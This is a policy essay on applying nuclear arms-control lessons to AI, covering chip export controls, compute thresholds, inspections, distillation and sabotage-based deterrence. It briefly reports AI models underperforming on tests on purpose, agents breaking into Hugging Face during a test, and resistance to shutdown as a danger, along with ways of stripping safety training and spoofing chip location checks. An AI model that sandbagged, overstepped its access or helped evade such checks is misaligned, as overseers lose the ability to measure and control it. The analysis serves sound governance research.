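A customer might get around the limit by renting from several operators and staying below the limit with each one. The rule counts data centres together if they share work over a network, but Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. The licence requirement also depends on what the seller knows about the customer. The rule directs sellers to investigate indirect owners, but a customer could still fool them with a well-made shell company. It will take months to see whether the rule works.

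### What export controls have done to Chinese developers

Chinese companies clearly have less and worse hardware than they would have had without the controls. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI compute before the controls began. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025, but Epoch AI judged them insufficient for frontier training because many had defects and the supply was split among several developers. Feith says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that one of Huawei's newest chips still falls short of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022.

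The effect on the models is less clear. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 report in The Business Times, says Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. The claim comes from unnamed sources, and a company facing a new rule has reason to emphasise the harm. If it is accurate, overseas chips have been important to one of China's best developers, and the earlier controls left it able to keep developing models.

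Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one of UK AISI's simulated networks, within months of the American model. The export controls may have delayed that result but did not prevent it. Nobody can observe how strong Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips, so the length of any delay is guesswork.

### Finding a data centre

The largest AI data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the computers in Colossus 2, the largest then operating, could draw 946 megawatts, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023. There are more now, but the IAEA already inspects over 1,300 nuclear facilities, according to Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre (2026).

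A frontier training run is easier to detect by its electricity use than a secret bomb programme. A modern centrifuge plant can enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year on less than 100 kilowatts, which would hardly stand out. But uranium leaves traces that inspectors can test for, while chips moved out of a warehouse leave no such residue. IAEA inspectors took samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found processed uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain.

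Smaller AI sites are much easier to hide. An operator could put one underground or inside a factory, and satellite pictures do not show what the chips are doing. Most data centres do ordinary work alongside AI, so an inspector who finds the building still needs the owner's records or some way to check the machines.

A developer could also divide one training run among several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects that, under a ban on large runs, cheats would turn to this method. It is difficult because the chips must keep exchanging what they have learned, and connections between cities are far slower than those inside a building. In early 2024 Sastry and colleagues considered training on a very widely scattered network technically infeasible. Later that year the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on up to 112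 H100s across three continents. A standard rule of thumb gives the size of the run:

6 operations × 10 billion weights × 1 trillion pieces of text ≈ 6 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 330 times less than GPT-4 took. It is also six times the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval, so scattered sites could already exceed the lower limit in their proposal. This is much weaker evidence that anyone could secretly train a frontier model this way.

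### Registries, location checks and inspections

A registry would record an identity and an owner for every advanced chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a worldwide one that follows each chip from the factory to the data centre, with checks on every buyer. Inspectors would not have to look at all the chips. They could pick serial numbers at random and ask the owner to produce those chips. If the owner had secretly sold 1% of a very large stock, a check of 300 would probably catch it:

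chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This works only for registered chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore stresses the need to secure the supply chain, for example by monitoring factories so that each chip is registered when it is made. A registry started today would miss the hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips already in use.

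Chips could also report where they are. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a message and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 km away. This check doesn't require an inspector to visit and reveals only a rough location, which makes it easier for owners to accept. But anyone who extracted the key could use it to reply from another machine, making a smuggled chip appear to be in its approved location.

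Checking what the chips are used for is harder. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would keep inspectors in declared data centres at all times. Inspectors could limit the speed of the connections between chips, since large training runs need fast connections more than ordinary use does. If they could not rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off. But training has become less distinct from ordinary use, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks, and much of that computation resembles the computation used to answer customers.

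*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares checks on chips with more than fifty years of nuclear inspections. Baker argues that, if governments prepare, the main obstacles would be no worse than those they have already overcome. Companies would fear that inspectors might steal their secrets, but nearly all states have disclosed where their civilian nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

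This would take substantial preparation. Engineers would first have to develop affordable ways to check a chip without exposing the owner's data or software. Governments would also need to set up a limited inspection system early, so that they could expand it quickly if they became more worried. Every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. For instance, the two superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

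The nuclear record partly supports this optimism. Baker counts seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and none acquired them while still a member, although North Korea did after announcing its withdrawal. No state is known to have tried to take a significant quantity of material from a plant under full safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that routine inspections missed. Iraq came close to building a bomb, which led governments to adopt the stronger inspections of the additional protocol.

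Those stronger inspections have had no known major failure, but Baker admits that they are nearly untested against secret plants. In 2021 the IAEA was still working to rule out undeclared activity in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted the inspections. It also relies on tips from national intelligence agencies to find suspect sites. An AI inspectorate would probably do well at declared data centres but depend on intelligence agencies to find undeclared ones.

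Baker covers only large-scale training on specialised chips, and notes that governments were less willing to pay for checks on AI than for nuclear ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that any trained expert can confirm, whereas AI researchers have no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome in advance. This is a serious problem for a treaty that requires AI to be safe. It matters less for one that limits the number of chips or the size of a training run, since inspectors can measure both, but the limit still has to be set at the right level.

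### A limit that goes out of date

Suppose a government sets a limit at 10^26 FLOP because it believes that models trained with that much compute are dangerous. The compute needed for the same ability then falls by two-thirds a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use:

after one year: 10^26 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP

after two years: 10^26 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

after three years: 10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

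By then a developer could build the model that worried the government with less than a fifth of the compute that GPT-4 took, far below the limit. At the prices and chip speeds that Sastry and colleagues used in 2024, renting enough chips would cost about $19 million instead of $520 million.

The assumed rate is close to the best-known measurement. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) examined models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The table applies that range to the same limit and shows how many H100s would finish the run in 100 days, again at 30% of full speed.

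| Time for the compute needed to halve | FLOP needed after three years | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 10^26 | 39,000 |
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6,600 |
| 8 months (central estimate) | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1,700 |
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10^23 | 270 |

Better methods therefore make a training run easier to hide as well as cheaper. An H100 and its share of the server draw up to about 1.3 kilowatts, so a run on 39,000 of them needs around 50 megawatts. After three years of progress at the central rate, the same run would take 1,700 chips and about 2 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use, and inspectors would have to find a much smaller building.

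Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to skill at hacking or biology. Their data also end in 2023, and progress may have sped up since then, as METR's study of AI progress at Anthropic suggests. If the halving time had dropped to four months, the same ability would need only 2 × 10^23 FLOP after three years. Nobody has shown that the halving time has dropped that far, but a regulator would have to allow for the possibility.

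The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg, and the physics that sets its scale has not changed since 1945, whereas the AI limit in the example changes by a factor of 27 in three years.

Kamel expects export controls on chips to become outdated for the same reason. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the limit, lowering it when a new model matches an older one's test scores with less compute. This would help, though the panel would need good tests and the power to act quickly. Each reduction would also bring more developers under the rules, including some universities and small companies.

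If the limit is instead meant to catch only the largest models, it would have to rise. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite figures showing that the compute used for top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would grow from 10^26 to about 9 × 10^27 FLOP in three years. A single number cannot for long both contain a particular ability and single out the developers who are furthest ahead, so a government has to decide which of the two it wants.

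Some dangerous models may never need much compute. Sastry and colleagues point out that models specialised in biology can be useful with very little compute, and that controls on large clusters would not cover them.

### Copies and distillation

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that advanced AI and nuclear weapons both need scarce physical inputs. They think the similarity ends once a model exists, because very little can stop an openly released model from spreading. By contrast, reactors, fuel and centrifuges are relatively easy to notice when they are moved across a border.

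Developers train released models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo this training. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. The model then answered the vast majority of harmful requests. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of UK AISI's hacking tasks, even without any such modification.

Chips still limit how many copies of a model someone can run at once. A criminal with a few chips could use a released model but could not run it for millions of people or launch an attack with thousands of agents. This protects somewhat against the largest misuse, but very little against a person who just needs good advice about a pathogen.

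The United States has dropped its plan to control weights directly. A rule from January 2025 would have put the weights of some advanced models on the export control list. The government never enforced it, and the rule of November 2026 formally removed it.

Distillation lets a developer gain abilities from a stronger model without access to its weights. The developer sends that model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Much of the heavy computing has then already happened on someone else's chips. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model to improve several much smaller ones. The method also works on a rival's model.

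In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one American official considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. None of these three sources is neutral, and published evidence does not settle how much distillation contributed. Restricting chips would not stop distillation. To stop it, the company running the stronger model would have to identify the customers copying the model and cut them off.

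### Whether AI has an excludable input

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) concludes that AI has no input that can be withheld from others the way plutonium or enriched uranium can. It describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which can work only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. Chips are the closest equivalent, but people smuggle them, Chinese companies can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. What the chips produce can also spread as software.

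The evidence supports each of these points to some degree, but the conclusion that AI has no excludable input is too strong. Nuclear materials are not perfectly excludable either, since several states have built their own enrichment plants. China has tried for years to get as many advanced chips as it wanted, but despite its very large economy, ChinaTalk estimates that it has only about a seventh of the world's supply. A terrorist group or a small state would find it far harder to get them. Restricting chips can keep most of the world from training a frontier model, but it can't keep a major power from training a good one.

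AI Frontiers concedes that export controls give a country a window of time before its competitors catch up. To estimate roughly how long, suppose a developer has a tenth of the leader's compute, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. If the developer's supply stays the same, it would match the leader's present model after about 2.1 years (3^2.1 ≈ 10). If its supply also grows 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the recent growth in sales of AI computing power, it would need about 14 months (7.5^1.14 ≈ 10).

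The actual gap between American and Chinese developers seems to be shorter. Scher and colleagues estimate it at about six months, and Kimi's results on the hacking tests are consistent with that. Distillation, rented chips and published research could explain why the gap is shorter than calculated, or the best Chinese developers may have more than a tenth of the leaders' compute. Stricter controls might lengthen the gap, but the calculation suggests they would add months or a couple of years rather than decades.

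The benefit of those months of delay depends on the threat. AI Frontiers observes that even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI depends on how good it is. A government that wants a military lead over its rival therefore gains from every month of delay. A terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, and against this threat the delay helps if defenders use the time to prepare. Sastry and colleagues expect risky abilities to become available on chips that nobody can control, and recommend that society use the largest and best-supervised systems to prepare defences before that happens.

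Covering only the largest systems makes more sense for loss of control, because in theory the most capable models pose the greatest danger. A few companies train those models in enormous data centres, and inspectors could find nearly all of these centres today. But as methods improve, the same abilities will need fewer chips, so a limit on compute would only give developers time to find a way to make such models safe.

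## What strict controls would cost

Limits on compute would give developers more time, but much of the burden would fall on people who have no wish to build anything dangerous. The size of that burden would depend on how low the limits are set and who enforces them.

### Chips have many uses

Uranium in bulk has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can stop tracking it at the power station, because keeping uranium out of weapons doesn't require monitoring how people use the electricity, even though electricity is as general-purpose as computing.

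Chips are different because the chip itself is general-purpose. The same hardware can train a chatbot, forecast the weather or screen possible drugs, and these uses look much alike from outside the building. AI Frontiers adds that a mistake in controlling AI would do more economic damage, because AI has uses in almost every industry while nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy.

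The usual reply is that governments could restrict only the largest clusters and training runs. These are few. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that 23 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above that level and 81 above 10^26, with upper estimates of 306 and 148. Even the upper estimates are well below the number of nuclear facilities that the IAEA inspects.

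Such runs would also use a small part of the world's computing. Taking the estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents sold so far, again at 30% of full speed:

20 million chips × 990 trillion operations per second × 30% ≈ 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP per second

5.9 × 10^21 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP a year

That is enough for about 1,900 runs of 10^26 FLOP a year. If each of the 81 forecast models took one run of that size, together they would use about 4% of one year's capacity. Some runs would be much larger, but the supply of chips is also growing.

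The reply works well for a rule that developers must report large training runs. It works less well for a ban. Although a ban would cover a few developers, inspectors couldn't be sure that nobody was breaking it without also checking the many data centres that claim to be doing something else.

One way to avoid constant visits is to build the checks into the chips. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that a chip that checks its own computations for misuse would contain a government-mandated security weakness, and at worst a backdoor for surveillance. This objection is serious for chips that report what they are computing, but much weaker for chips that report only their approximate location. The paper accepts some rules for data centres, such as faster building permits for owners who agree to strict cybersecurity.

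Some proposals also reach well below the largest systems. At the rental prices that Sastry and colleagues used in 2024, the main limits correspond to these costs:

| Training run | Cost of renting the chips | Rule that uses this limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | $520 million | Reporting, under the revoked US order of 2023 |
| 10^25 FLOP | $52 million | Extra duties, under the European Union's AI Act |
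| 10^24 FLOP | $5.2 million | Ban, proposed by Scher and colleagues |
| 10^22 FLOP | $52,000 | Approval and monitoring, proposed by Scher and colleagues |

A university department could afford a $52,000 training run. Under the draft agreement, the department would need permission for it, and inspectors would check that it used only approved methods.

These limits would also have to tighten as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, their limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to one in about two and a half years. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues say monitoring those would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. Their proposed ban on research into better algorithms would spare home computer owners this monitoring, but governments would have to supervise researchers'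 work through interviews, informants and intelligence gathering.

### Medicine, science and income

People could keep using existing models under the proposed halt, so they would lose only the improvements it prevented. Economists disagree widely about what those are worth. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years, or nearly $7 trillion a year. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American output by roughly 1% over a similar period. Both estimates were for AI much like what existed at the time, so they are of little help in judging what people would lose from a halt now.

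The benefits and dangers of AI both depend on how capable it will become, which is unknown. If Acemoglu's figure is about right for future systems too, a halt would give up little, but there would also be little reason to fear those systems. If AI can soon do the work of the best scientists, a halt could delay cures for major diseases, but the worry about losing control would also be most plausible. It is therefore a mistake to assume one level of capability when estimating the benefits and another when estimating the risks.

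About 60 million people die each year. If better AI led to treatments that prevented 1% of those deaths, a figure chosen only for illustration, a one-year delay would mean 600,000 more deaths and a twenty-year delay 12 million more. Twelve million is less than the 30 million expected deaths implied by the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk, but it is not negligible in comparison.

Exemptions could reduce the loss, since much scientific AI needs little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helped its makers win the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Scher and colleagues would not restrict a training run of that size. But ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP, the level at which their ban begins. Their draft allows exemptions for safe, specialised uses, and officials would have to decide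 whether ESM3 qualified. Models like it are among the most useful in medicine, but they might also help someone design a pathogen.

### Power over the technology

An official who can grant an exemption can also refuse one for a bad reason. The United States briefly faced this problem in June 2026. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned 18 days later.

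The order came after a hurried 24 hours. Researchers at Amazon, which also develops AI models, had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models would be used.

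Rasser says an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, but does not base the argument on it. Even if the danger was real, the government had no trusted way to test one company's claim against another's, and no remedy milder than a shutdown. Critics of a permanent review agency fear that industry would capture it or that politicians would misuse it. Rasser replies that both are easier without such an agency, and proposes one with its own legal powers and safeguards against capture. The June episode supports this by showing how badly an improvised control can go, but it doesn't show how well a planned one would work.

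A worldwide halt would concentrate much more power. Under the draft agreement, a council would govern the whole system, with the United States and China as its first members. The council would be small so that it could change the rules quickly. Other countries would face pressure to join, including economic sanctions if necessary.

Scher and colleagues answer the charge that their plan is authoritarian by comparing it with the alternative. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people could end up in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. That is a good answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. But if it is further off than they think, governments would gain the power to track chips and researchers decades before they needed it, and they might not give it back.

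Companies could also gain from strict rules. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a proposal by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe for an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms. They think an ordinary arms control treaty would fail because military and civilian AI are too entangled, and inspectors would have to see each country's military and economic secrets. The cartel would instead make members' military AI recognisable, for example through separate hardware or watermarks. Firms would join to charge governments higher prices and to avoid being shut out of valuable markets. Those incentives might make the scheme work, but customers would pay more and excluded rivals would lose business.

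### Countries without the technology

Some governments still resent that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets only five states keep nuclear weapons. India refused to sign it, and after India's 1998 nuclear tests, a senior Indian politician, Jaswant Singh, defended the decision in an article called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*.

An AI treaty would need an equivalent of the nuclear promise to share peaceful technology, and Scher and colleagues suggest offering members access to computing for permitted uses. But this offer would be worth less than its nuclear counterpart unless members could be very sure of keeping their access. Countries can burn gas if they can't buy reactor fuel, but if they can't train their own models, they have to rent foreign ones. In June 2026, foreign users of Fable 5 found that an American official could cut them off in a day. That gives governments a reason to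 want their own chips, whatever they think of the danger from AI.

### Sabotage as a means of enforcement

Some countries would refuse any deal, and others might cheat. Under the draft agreement, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use "other means" to disrupt a dangerous project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance even without a treaty, which is the basis of their concept of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The methods would escalate from spying to covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and then to missile strikes on data centres.

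The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state attacks first to stop something it fears, whereas a nuclear power deters attack by threatening to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They most want rivals to watch for AI research done entirely by AI systems, since this could produce a sudden lead or a loss of control.

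Critics doubt that the threat is believable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of the research institute RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, so no single moment would justify starting a war. The result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", he and two colleagues write.

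The more immediate danger is attacking a rival by mistake. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and the United States mistaking this for a bid for superintelligence. Suppose that a rival has a 5% chance of making such a bid in a given year, and that spies would detect a real bid 90% of the time but raise a false alarm in 10% of ordinary years. A government that attacked on every alarm would be wrong about two times out of three, because only about 32% of alarms would be real (0.045 ÷ 0.14). Spies can also miss real advances. Arnold notes that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025.

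Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that frightened states would consider sabotage even if nobody had written a theory of it. Agreed steps and regular talks would at least make their behaviour more predictable. They add that a threat need not have a precise trigger. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, yet nobody has taken the grid down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly supports their reply, finding that the risk of escalation rises under an open race as well as under deterrence. But it predicts that any standoff based on deterrence would be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would make projects harder to stop.

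The reply is less convincing as a defence of what MAIM's supporters recommend. They want states to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals would see it as an escalation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. It's hard to see how engineers could reliably do both, and security that was too weak would let criminals get the model.

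Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three parts, using the United States as the leader. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down:

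0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show how much has to go right. The remaining 75% includes cases where China does nothing and cases where the United States fights back, possibly with nuclear weapons. For Delaney, whether the gamble is worthwhile depends on how bad a nuclear war would be and how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe without a long pause.

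Another reason for caution is that military force can delay a nuclear programme and still leave inspectors knowing less about it. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's study of Iraqi sources, concluded that the attack prompted a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran, the IAEA could not say in 2026 where the country's enriched uranium was.

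Mazarr proposes that the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that data centres be protected by hiding, dispersing and hardening them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring attacks by making AI infrastructure more resilient. These plans carry less risk of war, but chip inspectors would find hidden and scattered data centres the hardest to check.

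### The price of regulating nuclear power

Civilian nuclear power is the closest thing to a test of how strict control affects a useful technology. In the United States, the cost of building a reactor rose steeply from the late 1960s, and after 1980 orders for new ones stopped for decades. The physicist Bernard Cohen estimated in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after adjusting for inflation.

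Later work attributes less of the rise in costs to regulation. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Joule*, broke down the costs of American nuclear plants over five decades. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only some of that increase. Workers at recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

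The two explanations overlap, because a rule that changes halfway through construction requires extra supervision and rework. South Korea also licensed its reactors, and Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that its construction costs fell over time, though critics noted that the Korean figures came from the industry. The American rise was therefore not an inevitable result of licensing, and frequent changes of rules and design seem to have caused much of it.

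When utilities did not build reactors, they mostly burned coal and gas. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007), in *The Lancet*, estimated that European coal power caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mainly through air pollution, compared with about 3 for gas and fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so at those rates replacing one with coal would cause roughly 200 more deaths a year.

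Germany, for example, closed more than half of its nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) found that coal plants and imports filled most of the gap. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated about 1,100 such deaths a year.

Regulators probably did not intend any of this. A reactor accident makes headlines and ends careers, while deaths from coal smoke are scattered and anonymous. An AI regulator would also be tempted to be too cautious, since the public would blame it for approving a model that did harm but would never hear about a treatment that nobody discovered. The comparison is limited, though, because nuclear power's good safety record is partly due to strict regulation, and even the worst reactor accident could not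 end human control of the future.

These costs came from safety licensing and shutdowns, and the accounting of nuclear material was cheap by comparison. The IAEA spends roughly €160 million a year on verification, and the world's reactors generate about 2,600 terawatt-hours:

€160 million ÷ 2.6 billion megawatt-hours ≈ €0.06 per megawatt-hour

That is around a thousandth of the typical wholesale price of electricity. The figure leaves out what plant owners and governments spend on compliance, and the agency is short of money, but even ten times as much would add little to an electricity bill. In the nuclear industry, licensing was more expensive than tracking materials, although people often treat licensing as the milder option for AI. A register of large chip clusters might likewise cost developers less than a slow or unpredictable licence, provided governments used it to count chips and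 not to deny them to whole countries.

### The Manhattan Project as a model

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear non-proliferation, worries that comparing AI to nuclear weapons itself leads governments the wrong way. She notes that people who want to restrain AI and people who want to race for it both borrow from nuclear history. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI first. A few months later, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

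A government that sees AI as another Manhattan Project will tend to value speed and secrecy, and to treat safety work as a delay. It may also expect a clear end point, which the Manhattan Project had but AI may not. Gibbons instead wants to give the US government space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

She does find one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies can decide almost alone to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. But nuclear weapons policy has no equivalent of the decision to release, because a bomb does its damage directly, while a released model does harm later, when many different people misuse it.

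Her criticism therefore counts most heavily against a crash programme to reach superintelligence first, and against chip controls whose main purpose is to win that race. It is compatible with tests before release, and with a rule that someone outside the company must approve the riskiest models, much as some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to authorise a launch. It also doesn't weaken the case for securing model weights or tracking large clusters, because neither depends on AI being like a bomb. Even export controls could fit her aim if governments used the time they gained to prepare defences instead of building AI faster.

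*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. Domestic rules would not stop a dangerous system built abroad. But a government that has never inspected its own developers will struggle to persuade other countries to admit inspectors.

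## Thresholds and standards of proof for classifying AI

No country has a legal category for AI systems as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Before a government could use such a category to choose which systems to inspect, lawmakers would have to decide how much harm qualifies, what observation triggers classification, how strong the evidence must be, and who judges it.

### Section 51 of the Atomic Energy Act

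The United States has had a procedure for classifying nuclear materials since 1946, and rewrote it in 1954 as section 51 of a new Atomic Energy Act. This section lets the nuclear regulator add a substance to the list of "special nuclear material", which already includes plutonium and enriched uranium. The regulator must find that the substance can release "substantial quantities of atomic energy" and that controlling it serves national defence and security. The president must agree in writing. Congress then has thirty days in session to consider the decision before it takes effect, unless its energy committees waive the wait. After that, people need a licence to own, move or import the substance. The licence conditions depend on the substance's physical properties, quantity and intended use.

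One finding is whether a substance releases enough energy, which physicists can test. The other is a political judgement about security, which the president has to sign. Neither requires anyone to estimate how likely a theft or a war is. Because the two findings are separate, readers can tell whether a critic is disputing the science or the policy.

A substance can pass the scientific test and still not need the strictest control. In 1999 the IAEA's board considered neptunium and americium, two elements that could in principle fuel a bomb. It judged that they posed much less risk than uranium or plutonium, and chose voluntary reporting and some monitoring.

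An AI law that followed this approach could require separate findings that a system has a specified dangerous ability and that controlling it is in the public interest. The main difficulty is that an AI model, unlike plutonium, can gain abilities from more training or better software tools. A thirty-day wait would also be long by the industry's standards. In 2026, OpenAI released its Astra model 27 days after first warning about it.

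### How much harm qualifies

Existing definitions of catastrophic harm differ enormously:

| Source | Harm that qualifies |
|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| IAEA's significant quantity | One bomb, which could kill around 100,000 people |
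| "Catastrophe" in the 2022 forecasting tournament | The death of more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people |

A model could belong in the highest class under the first two definitions without posing a threat close to that of nuclear war. A regulator could still be right to restrict it, but the classification would not support the claim that it is as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for dangerous AI abilities only when the danger can be measured and meets certain other conditions. It has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It has none for a model's ability to resist shutdown or spread copies of itself, because OpenAI considers the research too immature. The formal system therefore largely excludes the danger that most worries supporters of strict controls.

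### What could trigger a finding

The European Union and California both use training compute to classify AI models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also classify smaller models as posing systemic risk. California's law sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

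Compute is a useful trigger because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, so a regulator can step in before a dangerous system exists. But compute is only a proxy for ability, and the tenfold gap between the two laws' limits suggests that neither was set by measuring where models become dangerous. Any fixed limit also goes out of date as algorithms improve.

Adding a threshold for the developer's size creates another gap. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed mandatory independent testing for models above 10^25 FLOP whose developers earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. This would exempt universities and start-ups, but also a small company that had copied a leading model's abilities through distillation.

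A threshold based on tested ability is closer to what matters, but tests can underestimate a model. Testers may fail to get its best performance, so OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound. The model may also do badly on purpose. Testing requires a finished or partly trained model, and by then someone could steal it or it could do damage. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of this kind.

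Nuclear regulators also use probabilities. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident. With the accident rates of the time, that came to about 1 in 2 million a year. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Spread evenly over 78 years, this is a far larger risk to each person:

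0.38% ÷ 78 ≈ 0.005% a year, or about 1 in 20,000

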